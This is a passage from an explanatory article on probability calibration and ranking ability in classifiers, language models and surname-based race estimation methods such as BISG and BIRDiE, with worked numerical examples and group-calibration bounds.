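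Anyone who wants to flag more patients can lower the threshold instead of oversampling. In the example with 24 copies, flagging everyone above 4% before rebalancing selects the same people as flagging everyone above 50% after it, and keeps the original probabilities usable. If oversampling has only shifted the base rate, dividing the odds by 24 also recovers the original probabilities. This correction may not work as well for real models. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration didn't fully correct the probabilities, but they did not test recalibration thoroughly themselves. They also tested only equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A milder ratio, such as one positive case to four negative ones, would distort the probabilities less.

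### Choosing a model, then recalibrating it

Manokhin ranked 21 classifiers using results from *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026). Manokhin and Grønhaug split the data for each of the 30 tasks in five ways, which gives 150 tests per classifier. The table shows some of the average ranks, where 1 is best and 21 is worst.

| Classifier | AUROC rank | Calibration rank (Z statistic) |
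|---|---|---|
| TabICL, a pretrained model for data in tables | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| CatBoost | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| XGBoost | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Logistic regression | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Support vector machine | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Base rate for everyone | 20.5 | 2.1 |

The base-rate forecast has the best calibration on both the Z statistic and a measure related to the ECE, so its lead doesn't depend on which one is used. The support vector machine comes closest to it in calibration and also ranks cases poorly, so calibration alone is a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

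Venn–Abers calibration also had opposite effects on the log scores of XGBoost and CatBoost. XGBoost's log score improved by 12.6% on average, and it improved in 85% of tests, while CatBoost's became 2.1% worse. The Z statistic improved for both models. Its average size fell by 32% for CatBoost and from 8.70 to 1.26 for XGBoost, and 1.26 is within the range that chance would explain.

Recalibration also needs held-out cases, which Manokhin and Grønhaug took from the training data, so the recalibrated models learned from fewer examples than the originals. They point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in performance comes from recalibration or from the smaller training set. Some of the harm to CatBoost may therefore be due to having less training data.

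Across all 21 classifiers, Venn–Abers improved the log score by 14% on average. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, improved it by nearly as much on average, and in more of the tests (67% compared with 63%). Platt scaling improved it in only half of the tests. Isotonic regression made the average log score slightly worse but improved the average Brier score by 3.7%. It can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and the log score has no limit on the penalty when these are wrong.

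*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, casts doubt on Manokhin's general advice to use Venn–Abers for models like XGBoost. It covered nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model and one dataset, and ranked recalibration methods, including doing nothing, by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. On 832 yes-or-no tasks with traditional models, the best methods won about 60% of their comparisons, and doing nothing won about half. On tabular data, Venn–Abers was barely better than doing nothing. For image classifiers, doing nothing won less than 20% of its comparisons, and Venn–Abers came fourth. Win rates don't measure the size of an improvement, so recalibration could still help a few badly calibrated models a lot.

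*CalArena* also found that binning methods, which replace every score in a bin with the observed frequency, improved the ECE but often made the Brier score worse than no recalibration. The ECE does not measure the information lost when different scores become tied, and it favours these methods because it also uses bins. Smooth corrections, including beta calibration and Platt scaling applied to the log odds, performed best on yes-or-no tasks.

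### When better ranking comes with better calibration

Good discrimination and good calibration often go together across very different models. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that look for diabetic eye disease and signs of glaucoma in retinal photographs. It evaluated 532 combinations of model, dataset, task and method, using ten public datasets. On average, models with a higher AUROC had a lower ECE.

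The averages below cover all three tasks. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on top of an existing image model, while the prompted models answer yes or no without that training.

| Type of model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| General image models, linear probe | 0.828 | 0.209 |
| Image-and-text models for eye care, linear probe | 0.773 | 0.182 |
| Medical language models that accept images, prompted | 0.803 | 0.194 |
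| General language models that accept images, prompted | 0.658 | 0.388 |

The clearest example is MedGemma-27B, a language model with medical training, which had an AUROC of 0.777 and an ECE of 0.19. Gemma-3-27B, the general version of the same size, had an AUROC of 0.648 and an ECE of 0.57. A model that can't interpret retinal photographs but gives confident answers will do badly on both measures, and learning to interpret the photographs improves both.

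This doesn't contradict the evidence on rebalancing or label smoothing, which comes from changing only one thing about a model. Restrepo and colleagues included an experiment of that kind in the same benchmark, fine-tuning the language models on retinal photographs and running 228 tests. On new photographs from the same source, the ECE fell by 0.040, but the AUROC rose by only 0.004, which was not significant. Fine-tuning had changed the probabilities the models assigned to patients but had hardly changed the order in which they ranked them.

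The average relationship also has exceptions. On glaucoma, eye-care models not trained for the task had the lowest ECE of any group, 0.162, but their AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. "Better calibrated" is also relative here, since even the best group in the table had an average gap of 18 percentage points.

### Language models after post-training

Language models can express confidence through the probability they assign to an answer or through a stated number, such as "80% sure". AUROC usually measures how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as it does with label smoothing.

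Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models are generally well calibrated after the first stage and significantly worse calibrated after the second. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration worsens even when accuracy improves. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks award zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

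Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, is a common part of post-training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the model Qwen3-8B while it learned to solve mathematics problems this way. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was very confident even in wrong answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that AUROC fell steadily during such training as accuracy increased. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the model isn't trained to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

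*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared types of post-training on the same starting model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, gave an AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. Reinforcement learning barely changed the AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809, and slightly lowered the ECE, to 0.135. That small gain in calibration came from higher accuracy. If a model is always 95% confident and its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.10, even though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

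*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of versions of Qwen2.5-7B before they began to reason about a mathematics problem. The average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it later got wrong. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the AUROC also fell from 0.613 to 0.255 on the largest, which has 500 problems.

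Supervised fine-tuning helped in one study and hurt in the other. The studies differed in when they measured confidence and in their training examples. *Know When You're Wrong* trained the model on its own correct answers for reasoning tasks, while *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* used long reasoning chains written by a different model. The name of a training method is therefore not enough to predict its effect on calibration or discrimination.

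Rewarding good calibration directly can lower AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three reinforcement learning methods for improving the confidence a model states. The Brier score and ECE improved during training, but AUROC fell. The models tried only a few different confidence values for each question, so they had little chance to learn finer distinctions. A preliminary round of supervised training doubled the number of values they tried, and all three measures then improved without a loss of accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give a confidence both before and after reasoning, also warns that targeting only ECE or only AUROC can make the other worse. None of the methods it was compared with beat it on both measures.

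### AI systems that forecast events

Language models also forecast elections, court decisions and other uncertain events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) judges them by ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Its AUROC is not interchangeable with a weather forecaster's, because it compares correct and incorrect predictions rather than days with and without rain.

Adding a processing step to a forecaster doesn't necessarily improve its ranking. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rank 200 cases by the probability of a violation finding. The model's direct output had an AUROC of 0.851, but this fell to 0.783 when the researchers passed the output through a system for combining uncertain evidence. A much simpler model based on word frequencies reached 0.831 through the same system. Half the cases were positive, so probabilities calibrated on this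 sample would need adjusting for any other base rate.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) compares AI forecasters with the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It measures an AI's advantage as the market's Brier score minus the AI's, then splits that advantage into discrimination and calibration. If the market is calibrated, the advantage equals the AI's gain in discrimination minus its calibration error. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose Ben's forecasts were the market's and Dan's were the AI's. The AI would gain 0.12 from better information and lose 0.0081 through exaggeration, for an advantage of 0.112. If the gain were smaller, overconfidence could cancel it entirely.

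The mix of questions also affects which skills the Brier score rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a test with 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would score 0.149 on average. One who predicted all the rare events perfectly but said 50% on the other questions would improve this only to 0.125. Another could get the same score by giving the base rate for the rare events, splitting the 50% questions into two equal groups, and correctly predicting a 28% chance for one group and 72% for the other. The forecaster who predicted the rare events would be far more useful to someone preparing for disasters. The paper therefore recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score, which gives more weight to rare events.

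## What do the curves show when the thing predicted is a person's group?

When a model predicts a person's group, the event is membership of a given group, and each group has its own calibration curve and AUROC. In the United States, researchers use such models mainly to estimate race and ethnicity, because the records they study often omit them. Most states, including California, don't collect race when people register to vote (*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, 2026), and neither do the tax authorities. Lending law requires fair treatment by race but prohibits collecting the information needed to check for it. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe this as a dilemma for any organisation that wants to monitor its own fairness.

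Names and addresses, however, are usually on file. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses them to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, mention that BISG was used in several voting rights cases and was partly the basis for a $98 million settlement over racially biased lending.

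### The BISG formula

BISG combines two kinds of census table. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the other gives that of each area, such as a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) or the much smaller census block.

Write r for race, s for surname and g for place. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(s | r, g) · P(r | g),

where ∝ means that the results for the different races still need scaling to add up to 1. The trouble is that no public table gives P(s | r, g), the frequency of a surname within one race in one place. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within each race. A surname would then be as common among the Black residents of one county as among Black people nationwide, so P(s | r, g) equals P(s | r). Applying Bayes' rule again, P(s | r) is proportional to P(r | s) / P(r), and the formula becomes

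P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(r | g) / P(r).

In an invented example with only two groups, one group makes up 12% of the country, 50% of the people with a certain surname and 60% of the people in a certain tract.

| | In the group | Not in the group |
|---|---|---|
| National share | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Share among people with the surname | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share in the tract | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Surname × tract ÷ national | 2.50 | 0.23 |
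| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Someone with this surname in this tract has a score of 0.92, higher than either the surname or the tract gives alone, because both shares are far above the national 12% and BISG treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Surname and address sometimes aren't separate evidence. Suppose everyone with the surname lives in tracts like this one. The address then adds nothing to the surname, and the correct probability is 0.50, the share in the surname table. BISG still gives 0.92, because it counts the same evidence once through the surname and again through the tract.

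The error can also go the other way. Greengard and Gelman give the example of Fort Lee, a New Jersey town where many people have Korean surnames. In nearby Manhattan, Chinese surnames are far more typical of Asian residents. Korean surnames are therefore more common among Asian residents of Fort Lee than BISG assumes, and people with these surnames get Asian scores that are too low there and too high in Manhattan.

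To find out how much this matters, Greengard and Gelman calculated all of BISG's inputs from Florida's 2020 voter file, which records each voter's race, and tested BISG on the same voters. Since the inputs were exact, any error had to come from the independence assumption. The statewide total for every group was within about 2% of the truth, but BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties and Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90%. In nearly half of all counties, it missed at least a quarter of the Hispanic voters.

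### False zeros and extra names

The inputs are not exact in practice, and mistaken zero counts are especially harmful. If the census counted nobody from a group in a block, P(r | g) is 0 there. The formula multiplies by P(r | g), so everyone in the block gets a score of 0 for that group, whatever their surname.

Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, compared the 2010 census with the voter files of Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. The files cover about 38 million voters, about 91% of whom had reported their race. Nearly a million voters lived in a block where the census had found nobody of their own group. Some had moved in since, and the census had missed others. About 1% of White voters lived in such a block, compared with 20% of Asian voters.

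Their remedy, fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG), treats the census count as an imperfect measurement. To each group's count in the block, it adds 1 plus the number of other voters living there who are estimated to belong to that group. Suppose the census found 20 people in a block, all of them White. With five groups, the adjusted counts add up to 25, and the Asian share is 1/25, or 0.04, if we ignore the other voters. If a resident's surname is 90% Asian and the country is 5% Asian, BISG gives that resident an Asian score of 0. With the adjusted share, the score is 0.88, assuming that the other 10% of people with the surname are spread across the remaining groups in proportion to their size.

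Imai and colleagues then added more names, compiling tables of surnames, first names and middle names from the voter files and always leaving out the state they were testing. The table shows each group's AUROC, which they call accuracy.

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, census surnames | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| fBISG, census surnames | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
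| fBISG, more surnames | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| fBISG, surnames and first names | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| fBISG, surnames, first and middle names | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

For Asian voters, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.91 when fBISG accounted for false zeros, and to 0.94 with first and middle names added. Accounting for false zeros also moved most of the calibration curves closer to the diagonal, though the White curve became slightly worse. Adding first names left the curves almost unchanged, as did adding middle names for most groups.

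The first step corrected wrong probabilities. Giving an Asian voter a score of 0 for being Asian is a mistake, and fixing such mistakes can improve both ranking and calibration, as it did when Cara corrected her clerk's entries. The second step added information. A voter whose surname and address give a 0.5 chance of being Black may have a first name that raises it to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2. All three probabilities can be correct given the information used, so the ranking improves but the calibration curve need not change.

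The two steps also depend on each other. Without the correction for zeros, adding first and middle names to ordinary BISG raised the AUROC for Asian voters only from 0.82 to 0.83, because even a distinctive name cannot raise a score of 0.

This pattern has two exceptions. First, the White curve became worse, perhaps because adding 1 to every group's count changes the shares too much in small blocks. In the block with 20 White residents, it lowers the White share from 1 to 21/25, or 0.84. When Imai and colleagues assigned each voter to the most likely group, they misclassified 9% of White voters, up from 6%, which fits this explanation. Second, middle names slightly worsened the curves for Hispanic and Asian voters. New information keeps a forecast calibrated only if the model uses it correctly, and Imai and colleagues suspect that these groups have different customs for middle names.

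A calibration curve can also make false zeros look minor. In the six states, about 130,000 Asian voters lived in blocks where the census counted no Asian residents. If 10 million voters lived in such blocks (an invented figure), only 1.3% of the people with an Asian score of 0 would be Asian. The curve would start 1.3 percentage points above the corner of the plot, a gap few readers would notice, even though the method had wrongly given a fifth of all Asian voters a score of 0.

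### Surnames missing from the census list

The census publishes the racial make-up of a surname only if at least 100 people have it. The 2020 list has 156,620 surnames and covers about 90% of the population. For everyone else, BISG normally uses the national racial make-up in place of the surname's. The surname then cancels out of the formula, and the score is the group's share of the local population.

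This default can also skew the totals. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* examines it in a database of scientific articles, where about 19% of first authors had surnames without census data. Asian people make up a much larger share of the authors in the database than of the country's population, so the national default gives too few Asian authors and too many Black and Hispanic ones.

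In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) replace the default with an estimate based on similar names. They use a language model to convert each name into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that names with similar spelling or origins have similar lists. They then train a neural network to predict the racial make-up of listed surnames from their embeddings, and apply it to unlisted surnames. They call this embedding-powered BISG, or eBISG.

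Another version embeds the first, middle and last names together, so it can learn which combinations are typical of a group. BIFSG, the usual extension of BISG to first names, can't do this because it assumes first name and surname are independent within each race. Dasanaike and Imai trained the full-name version on 2 million voters from four Southern states and tested it on 2 million from North Carolina and Florida.

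The gains for voters with unlisted surnames were large. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in each group's estimated share of these voters in a tract.

| Group | North Carolina, BISG | North Carolina, full names | Florida, BISG | Florida, full names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Black | 10.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Hispanic | 12.2 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
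| Asian | 6.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

The gains were much smaller across all voters, because eBISG doesn't change the scores of voters with listed surnames. In North Carolina, for example, the error for Hispanic voters fell from 4.5 to 4.0 points.

The calibration results depend on which voters the curve includes. For all voters together, every method was reasonably well calibrated, and the full-name version was the best calibrated for every group. Among voters with unlisted surnames, the full-name version was still the best calibrated for Asian voters, but BIFSG was the best calibrated for Black voters. The full-name version was still better than BIFSG at separating Black voters with unlisted surnames from everyone else, so for this group the method with the best discrimination was not the best calibrated.

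Dasanaike and Imai consider the results for voters with unlisted surnames less important because few researchers would study these voters on their own. That is fair for a statewide total, but unlisted surnames are more common in communities with recent immigrant origins, and a study of one such community could include a much higher share of these voters than the state average.

### Scores from lists of names

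Many countries publish no table of names by group, and even the American tables don't separate Chinese from Korean surnames. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) starts instead from a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. A neural network then scores how well every surname fits each list.

These list scores can be useful for ranking, but they are not calibrated. For example, the list of Asian surnames includes "Lee", so Lee and similar names have high Asian scores, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The list scores don't account for the low base rate of Asian voters in Florida.

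Chasalow and colleagues correct this without knowing anyone's race. They sort surnames with similar list scores into clusters and compare where the clusters are common with where the groups live. Suppose county 1 is 10% Asian and 6% of its residents have a surname from a certain cluster, while county 2 is 30% Asian and the figure is 16%. If a share a of Asian people and a share b of everyone else have such surnames, then

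0.1a + 0.9b = 0.06 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.16,

which gives a = 0.51 and b = 0.01. In county 1, Asian residents with these surnames make up 5.1% of the population, out of 6% with these surnames in all, so the Asian score is 5.1/6, or 0.85. In county 2 it is 15.3/16, or 0.96.

Real data cover many more places than groups, so the method uses regression to find the best fit. It assumes that a cluster of surnames is equally common among a group's members everywhere. This assumption is weaker than BISG's, because individual surnames can be more common in some places than others as long as the cluster's overall share stays the same. In Florida and North Carolina, the resulting probabilities were about as accurate and well calibrated as BISG's.

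### Counting people

Adding up everyone's calibrated probabilities of belonging to a group gives the group's expected size without identifying its members. This works even if the AUROC is poor, such as when everyone's probability is the base rate.

Assigning each person to their most likely group doesn't have this property. Suppose 100 people each have a 0.6 chance of being White and a 0.4 chance of being Black. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 White people and 40 Black people, but assigning each person to their most likely group counts all 100 as White.

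Chasalow and colleagues compared the two methods using BISG scores for Florida voters. Counting each voter as a member of their most likely group overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. The mean error across all five groups was 2.3 points with counting and 1.0 with averaging. The error that remained with averaging shows that the BISG scores were not perfectly calibrated.

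The error rates that Imai and colleagues report for ordinary BISG show the cause. When they assigned each voter to the most likely group, they misclassified 36% of Black voters and 47% of Asian voters, but only 6% of White voters. They therefore wrongly added more people to the White category than they wrongly left out.

*Trends in medical debt in the United States* still assigns each borrower to the likeliest group, and it supports the choice of BISG with concordance statistics (another name for AUROC) of 0.93 to 0.95. Those values show that BISG ranks people well, but they can't show whether the resulting groups are the right size.

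### Raking to known totals

The true size of a group is sometimes known from another source. Greengard and Gelman use such figures to correct BISG by raking, which repeatedly rescales a table until its totals match known ones. They match each state's racial totals to a government survey of registered voters, and each county's surname counts to the voter file.

The raking formula multiplies all of a group's BISG scores in a state by the same constant, then rescales each voter's scores to add up to 1. In the example with two categories, the score of 0.92 means odds of 11 to 1. If BISG had overestimated the group's size in the state, raking might halve everyone's odds of belonging to it, lowering the 0.92 to 0.85 and a score of 0.10 to 0.05.

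Raking is therefore a form of recalibration, similar to changing the calibration intercept. With two groups, it could not change the AUROC. The results fit this. For a sample of Florida voters in 2020, the average error in the size of groups fell from 10% to 4%. The worst run of miscalibrated scores, measured by the Kuiper statistic (also called the ECCE), fell from 0.032 to 0.013 for Hispanic voters and from 0.018 to 0.003 for Black voters. But predictions for people with a particular surname in a particular county hardly improved. Their average log score fell from 0.257 to 0.250 in Florida and from 0.279 to 0.276 in North Carolina.

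A single constant for the whole state also cannot fix the problem with Korean surnames, because scores need to be raised in some counties and lowered in others. After raking, the errors in Florida and North Carolina still tended to depend on a county's size.

The known totals also have to be right. In North Carolina in 2020, 5.2% of registered voters were Hispanic according to the survey, compared with 2.9% in the voter file. Greengard and Gelman obtained the results above on samples of voters drawn to match the survey, so raking to a wrong total could give worse results.

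### Why calibrated scores can hide a disparity

Most researchers want to compare groups, for example by how often people vote or get a loan, as well as estimate their size. The usual method is to weight each person's outcome by their score, so someone with a score of 0.9 for being Black counts as 0.9 of a person in the average for Black people. This method can give a badly wrong answer even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

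Suppose 200 people live in one place, and each has one of two surnames. Half belong to a group that is 80% Democrats, and the rest belong to a group that is 20% Democrats.

| | Surname 1 (score 0.9) | Surname 2 (score 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 90, including 72 Democrats | 10, including 8 Democrats |
| Everyone else | 10, including 2 Democrats | 90, including 18 Democrats |
| All | 100, including 74 Democrats | 100, including 26 Democrats |

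The scores are calibrated and the AUROC is 0.90. Weighting people by their scores gives an estimated Democratic share of 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 26%, or 69.2%, for the group and 30.8% for everyone else. The estimated gap is 38.4 points, while the true gap is 60.

Everyone with the same surname gets the same weight, so each group's estimate includes some of the other group's outcomes. For example, of the 100 people with surname 1, 10 are not in the group, and they are much less likely to be Democrats than the other 90.

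In general, with two groups, the weighted estimate is too low by

E[Cov(Y, R | S, G)] / P(R = 1),

where Y is the outcome, R is 1 for members of the group, S is the surname and G is the place. The covariance measures how far membership and outcome go together among people with the same surname and address. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054 for both surnames. Dividing by the group's share, 0.5, gives 0.108, which is the difference between 80% and 69.2%.

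The bias disappears if group membership makes no difference to the outcome once the surname and address are known. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reviews job applications without seeing the applicants' race. Race can then affect the decision only through what is in the application, so weighting works if the scores use all of that information. Weighting rarely works for income, health or voting, which race can affect in many other ways.

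### BIRDiE

McCartan and colleagues make a different assumption: among people of the same race in the same place, the surname makes no difference to the outcome. In the example, group members are then equally likely to be Democrats whichever surname they have. Write a for the group's Democratic share and b for everyone else's. The two surnames give two equations:

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.74 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.26.

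The solution, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, is correct. The method needs calibrated scores because they are the coefficients in these equations. It also needs surnames with different scores, since a single surname would give only one equation for two unknowns.

Real data have thousands of surnames and many places with few people, so solving the equations directly can give noisy or impossible answers, such as a negative share. McCartan and colleagues instead use a statistical model called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It estimates each group's outcomes from the BISG scores, uses those estimates to update everyone's scores, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing much.

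The updated scores take the outcome into account. A Democrat with surname 1 gets a score of 72/74, or 0.97, and a non-Democrat with surname 1 gets 18/26, or 0.69. Weighting by these scores gives the correct 80% and 20%.

They tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's 2022 voter file, which records race and party. The table compares the invented example with the real gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration, using BISG scores based on surname and county.

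| Method | Gap in the example | Gap in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 60 points | 54.6 points |
| Weighting by score | 38.4 | 16.8 |
| Assigning the likeliest group | 48 | 26.5 |
| BIRDiE | 60 | 48.8 |

Weighting recovered less than a third of the real gap, while BIRDiE recovered almost 90% of it. Assigning each person to their most likely group did better than weighting here, but it isn't a safe alternative because its bias can go in either direction.

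McCartan and colleagues also checked their assumption. It could fail if, for example, White voters with Irish surnames favoured a different party from White voters with Italian surnames in the same county. They sorted surnames into nine groups by origin and found that party depended slightly on these groups, even among voters of the same race in the same county. Accounting for this changed the estimated party shares by only 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most.

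They then applied BIRDiE to 17 million American tax returns, where nobody could check its estimates. It estimated that 10.6% of White filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and 12% of Asian filers.

### Married women's surnames

BIRDiE's assumption also fails when a surname depends on marriage. Most married American women take their husband's surname. If an Asian woman marries a White man and takes the surname Miller, her new surname is evidence about his race rather than hers. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) found that BIFSG assigned 65% of Asian men to the right group but only 55% of Asian women in the same six Southern states.

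Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. So surname and party are correlated even among Asian women who live in the same place.

About 13% of Asian women in the data shared the surname of a partner of another race. Suppose these women have an average Asian score of 0.15 and other Asian women average 0.70 (both numbers are invented). If the scores are used as weights in an average for Asian women, the first group gets only 3% of the total weight instead of 13%. If that group is 15 points less Democratic than the other, the weighted average overstates how Democratic Asian women are by about 1.5 points. With the real data, Dasanaike's formula for this bias gives 1.6 points.

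BIRDiE's error was larger. In the three states that record party, the Democratic share was 5.2 points higher among Asian women than among Asian men, but BIRDiE's estimate was 9.4 points.

Dasanaike tried several corrections. Many women in the South keep their maiden name as a middle name, and using it as the surname where possible reduced the error in the gap from 4.2 to 2.8 points. Ignoring the surname of the remaining women who shared one with their partner reduced the error further, to 1.2 points. But this second correction discards useful evidence about women who married within their own group, and it raised the error in the estimated turnout difference between Black women and Black men from 0.3 to 1.0 points.

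In Lebanon, using a married woman's registered district to predict her religious sect can make the prediction less accurate. Women there keep their family name when they marry, but the state moves their voter registration to their husband's home district. Dasanaike tested predictions for women who were registered on another sect's list, nearly all of whom had probably married into it. Names alone identified the right sect for 52% of them. Adding the district reduced this to 29%, although it improved predictions for most other voters.

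## Why can a model be calibrated overall and wrong for one group?

If a model's errors for different groups go in opposite directions, they can cancel, and a calibration curve for the whole population won't show them. For example, BISG scores can be too high in one county and too low in the next, yet add up to roughly the right total for the state.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.30, and half of them belong to each of two groups.

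| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 0.30 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have the event | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Observed frequency | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At a score of 0.30, the pooled curve is on the diagonal, but the score is 10 percentage points too high for group A and 10 points too low for group B.

Group calibration rules this out, because it requires each group's own curve to lie on the diagonal. The pooled frequency is a weighted average of the groups' frequencies:

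P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(G = g | S = s) · P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g)

Among people given a score s, the overall frequency of the outcome is the average of each group's frequency, weighted by the number of people in the group with that score. If every group's frequency equals s, the average does too, so calibration within every group guarantees calibration overall. The reverse isn't true. If two groups have equal numbers of people with a score of 0.30, and the outcome occurs at a frequency of 0.20 in one and 0.40 in the other, the overall frequency is still 0.30, so the model is calibrated overall at that score but wrong for both groups.

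When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's curve is further from the diagonal. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 30% are in group A and 100 are in group B. If 29% of group A and 39% of group B have the event, there are 261 + 39 = 300 events, and the pooled curve is again on the diagonal. Group A's curve is 1 point off, which few readers would notice, while group B's is 9 points off.

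The cancellation also depends on the mix of patients. In the first example, a hospital where 800 of the 1,000 patients came from group B would have 360 events instead of 300. The model would be miscalibrated overall, even though the risk in each group had not changed.

### A limit on each group's error

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a model with good enough predictions overall can't be badly calibrated for a large group. They compare the model with an ideal forecaster who has all of the model's inputs, also knows each person's group, and always gives the correct probability, q. The model's excess loss is the difference between its average loss (for example, its Brier score) and the ideal forecaster's. A group's calibration gap is the average distance between its members' scores and the observed frequency in the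 group at those scores. The theorem states that

calibration gap ≤ 2 √(excess loss / (κ × group's share of the population)),

where κ is a constant that depends on the type of loss and equals 1 for the Brier score.

For the Brier score, a short argument gives an even tighter limit:

1. The excess loss is the average of (s − q)², the squared distance between the model's score and the correct probability.
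2. Among group members with the same score, the observed frequency is the average of q. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, so the group's calibration gap can't be larger than its average error, |s − q|.
3. An average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error.
4. The group contributes its share times its average squared error to the excess loss. Its average squared error is therefore at most the excess loss divided by its share.

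The calibration gap is thus at most √(excess loss / share). The published limit is twice as high, but it also covers sufficiency, which means that someone's group adds nothing to the prediction once we know their score. If 40% of the people with a score of 0.30 had the event in each group, the score would be sufficient but not calibrated. The heart transplant models that Pigot and colleagues tested came close to this pattern, predicting too many deaths overall but showing little sign that calibration differed by sex or race.

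In the example with two equal groups, every score is 0.10 away from the correct probability, so the excess loss is 0.10², or 0.01. The tighter limit on the gap is √(0.01 / 0.5), or about 0.14, and the actual gap is 0.10.

The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. With an excess loss of only 0.001, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Largest possible calibration gap |
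|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.32 |

A model could be wrong by 32 percentage points for everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population, and its Brier score would be only 0.001 worse than the ideal forecaster's.

Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from too little training data and the second from a type of model too simple to fit the true pattern, so more data and a more flexible model can reduce them. The third comes from missing information about the group, and equals the variance in true risk between groups among people with the same inputs. If the patients at 0.30 differ only in their group, this part is 0.10² = 0.01, and more data will not reduce it unless the model gets an input that distinguishes the groups.

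A model can also be miscalibrated for a small group when the inputs do reveal who belongs to it. Liu and colleagues construct prediction tasks in which every learning method is likely to leave a calibration gap of at least order 1/√m, where m is the number of group members in the training data. At that rate, increasing m from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the gap only about tenfold. This gap is a real error in the model, separate from the sampling noise that inflates a small group's measured ECE in a test.

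### Why ordinary training often comes close

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, with no constraint on groups. It often gets close to group calibration anyway, because miscalibration for a group raises the loss. In the first example, changing group A's scores from 0.30 to 0.20 and group B's from 0.30 to 0.40 would improve the Brier score by 0.01. A flexible model can learn this correction if its inputs include the group or other features that predict it.

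Logistic regression shows part of the mechanism. Without any penalty on the size of the weights, the best fit satisfies

Σ (y − s) x = 0

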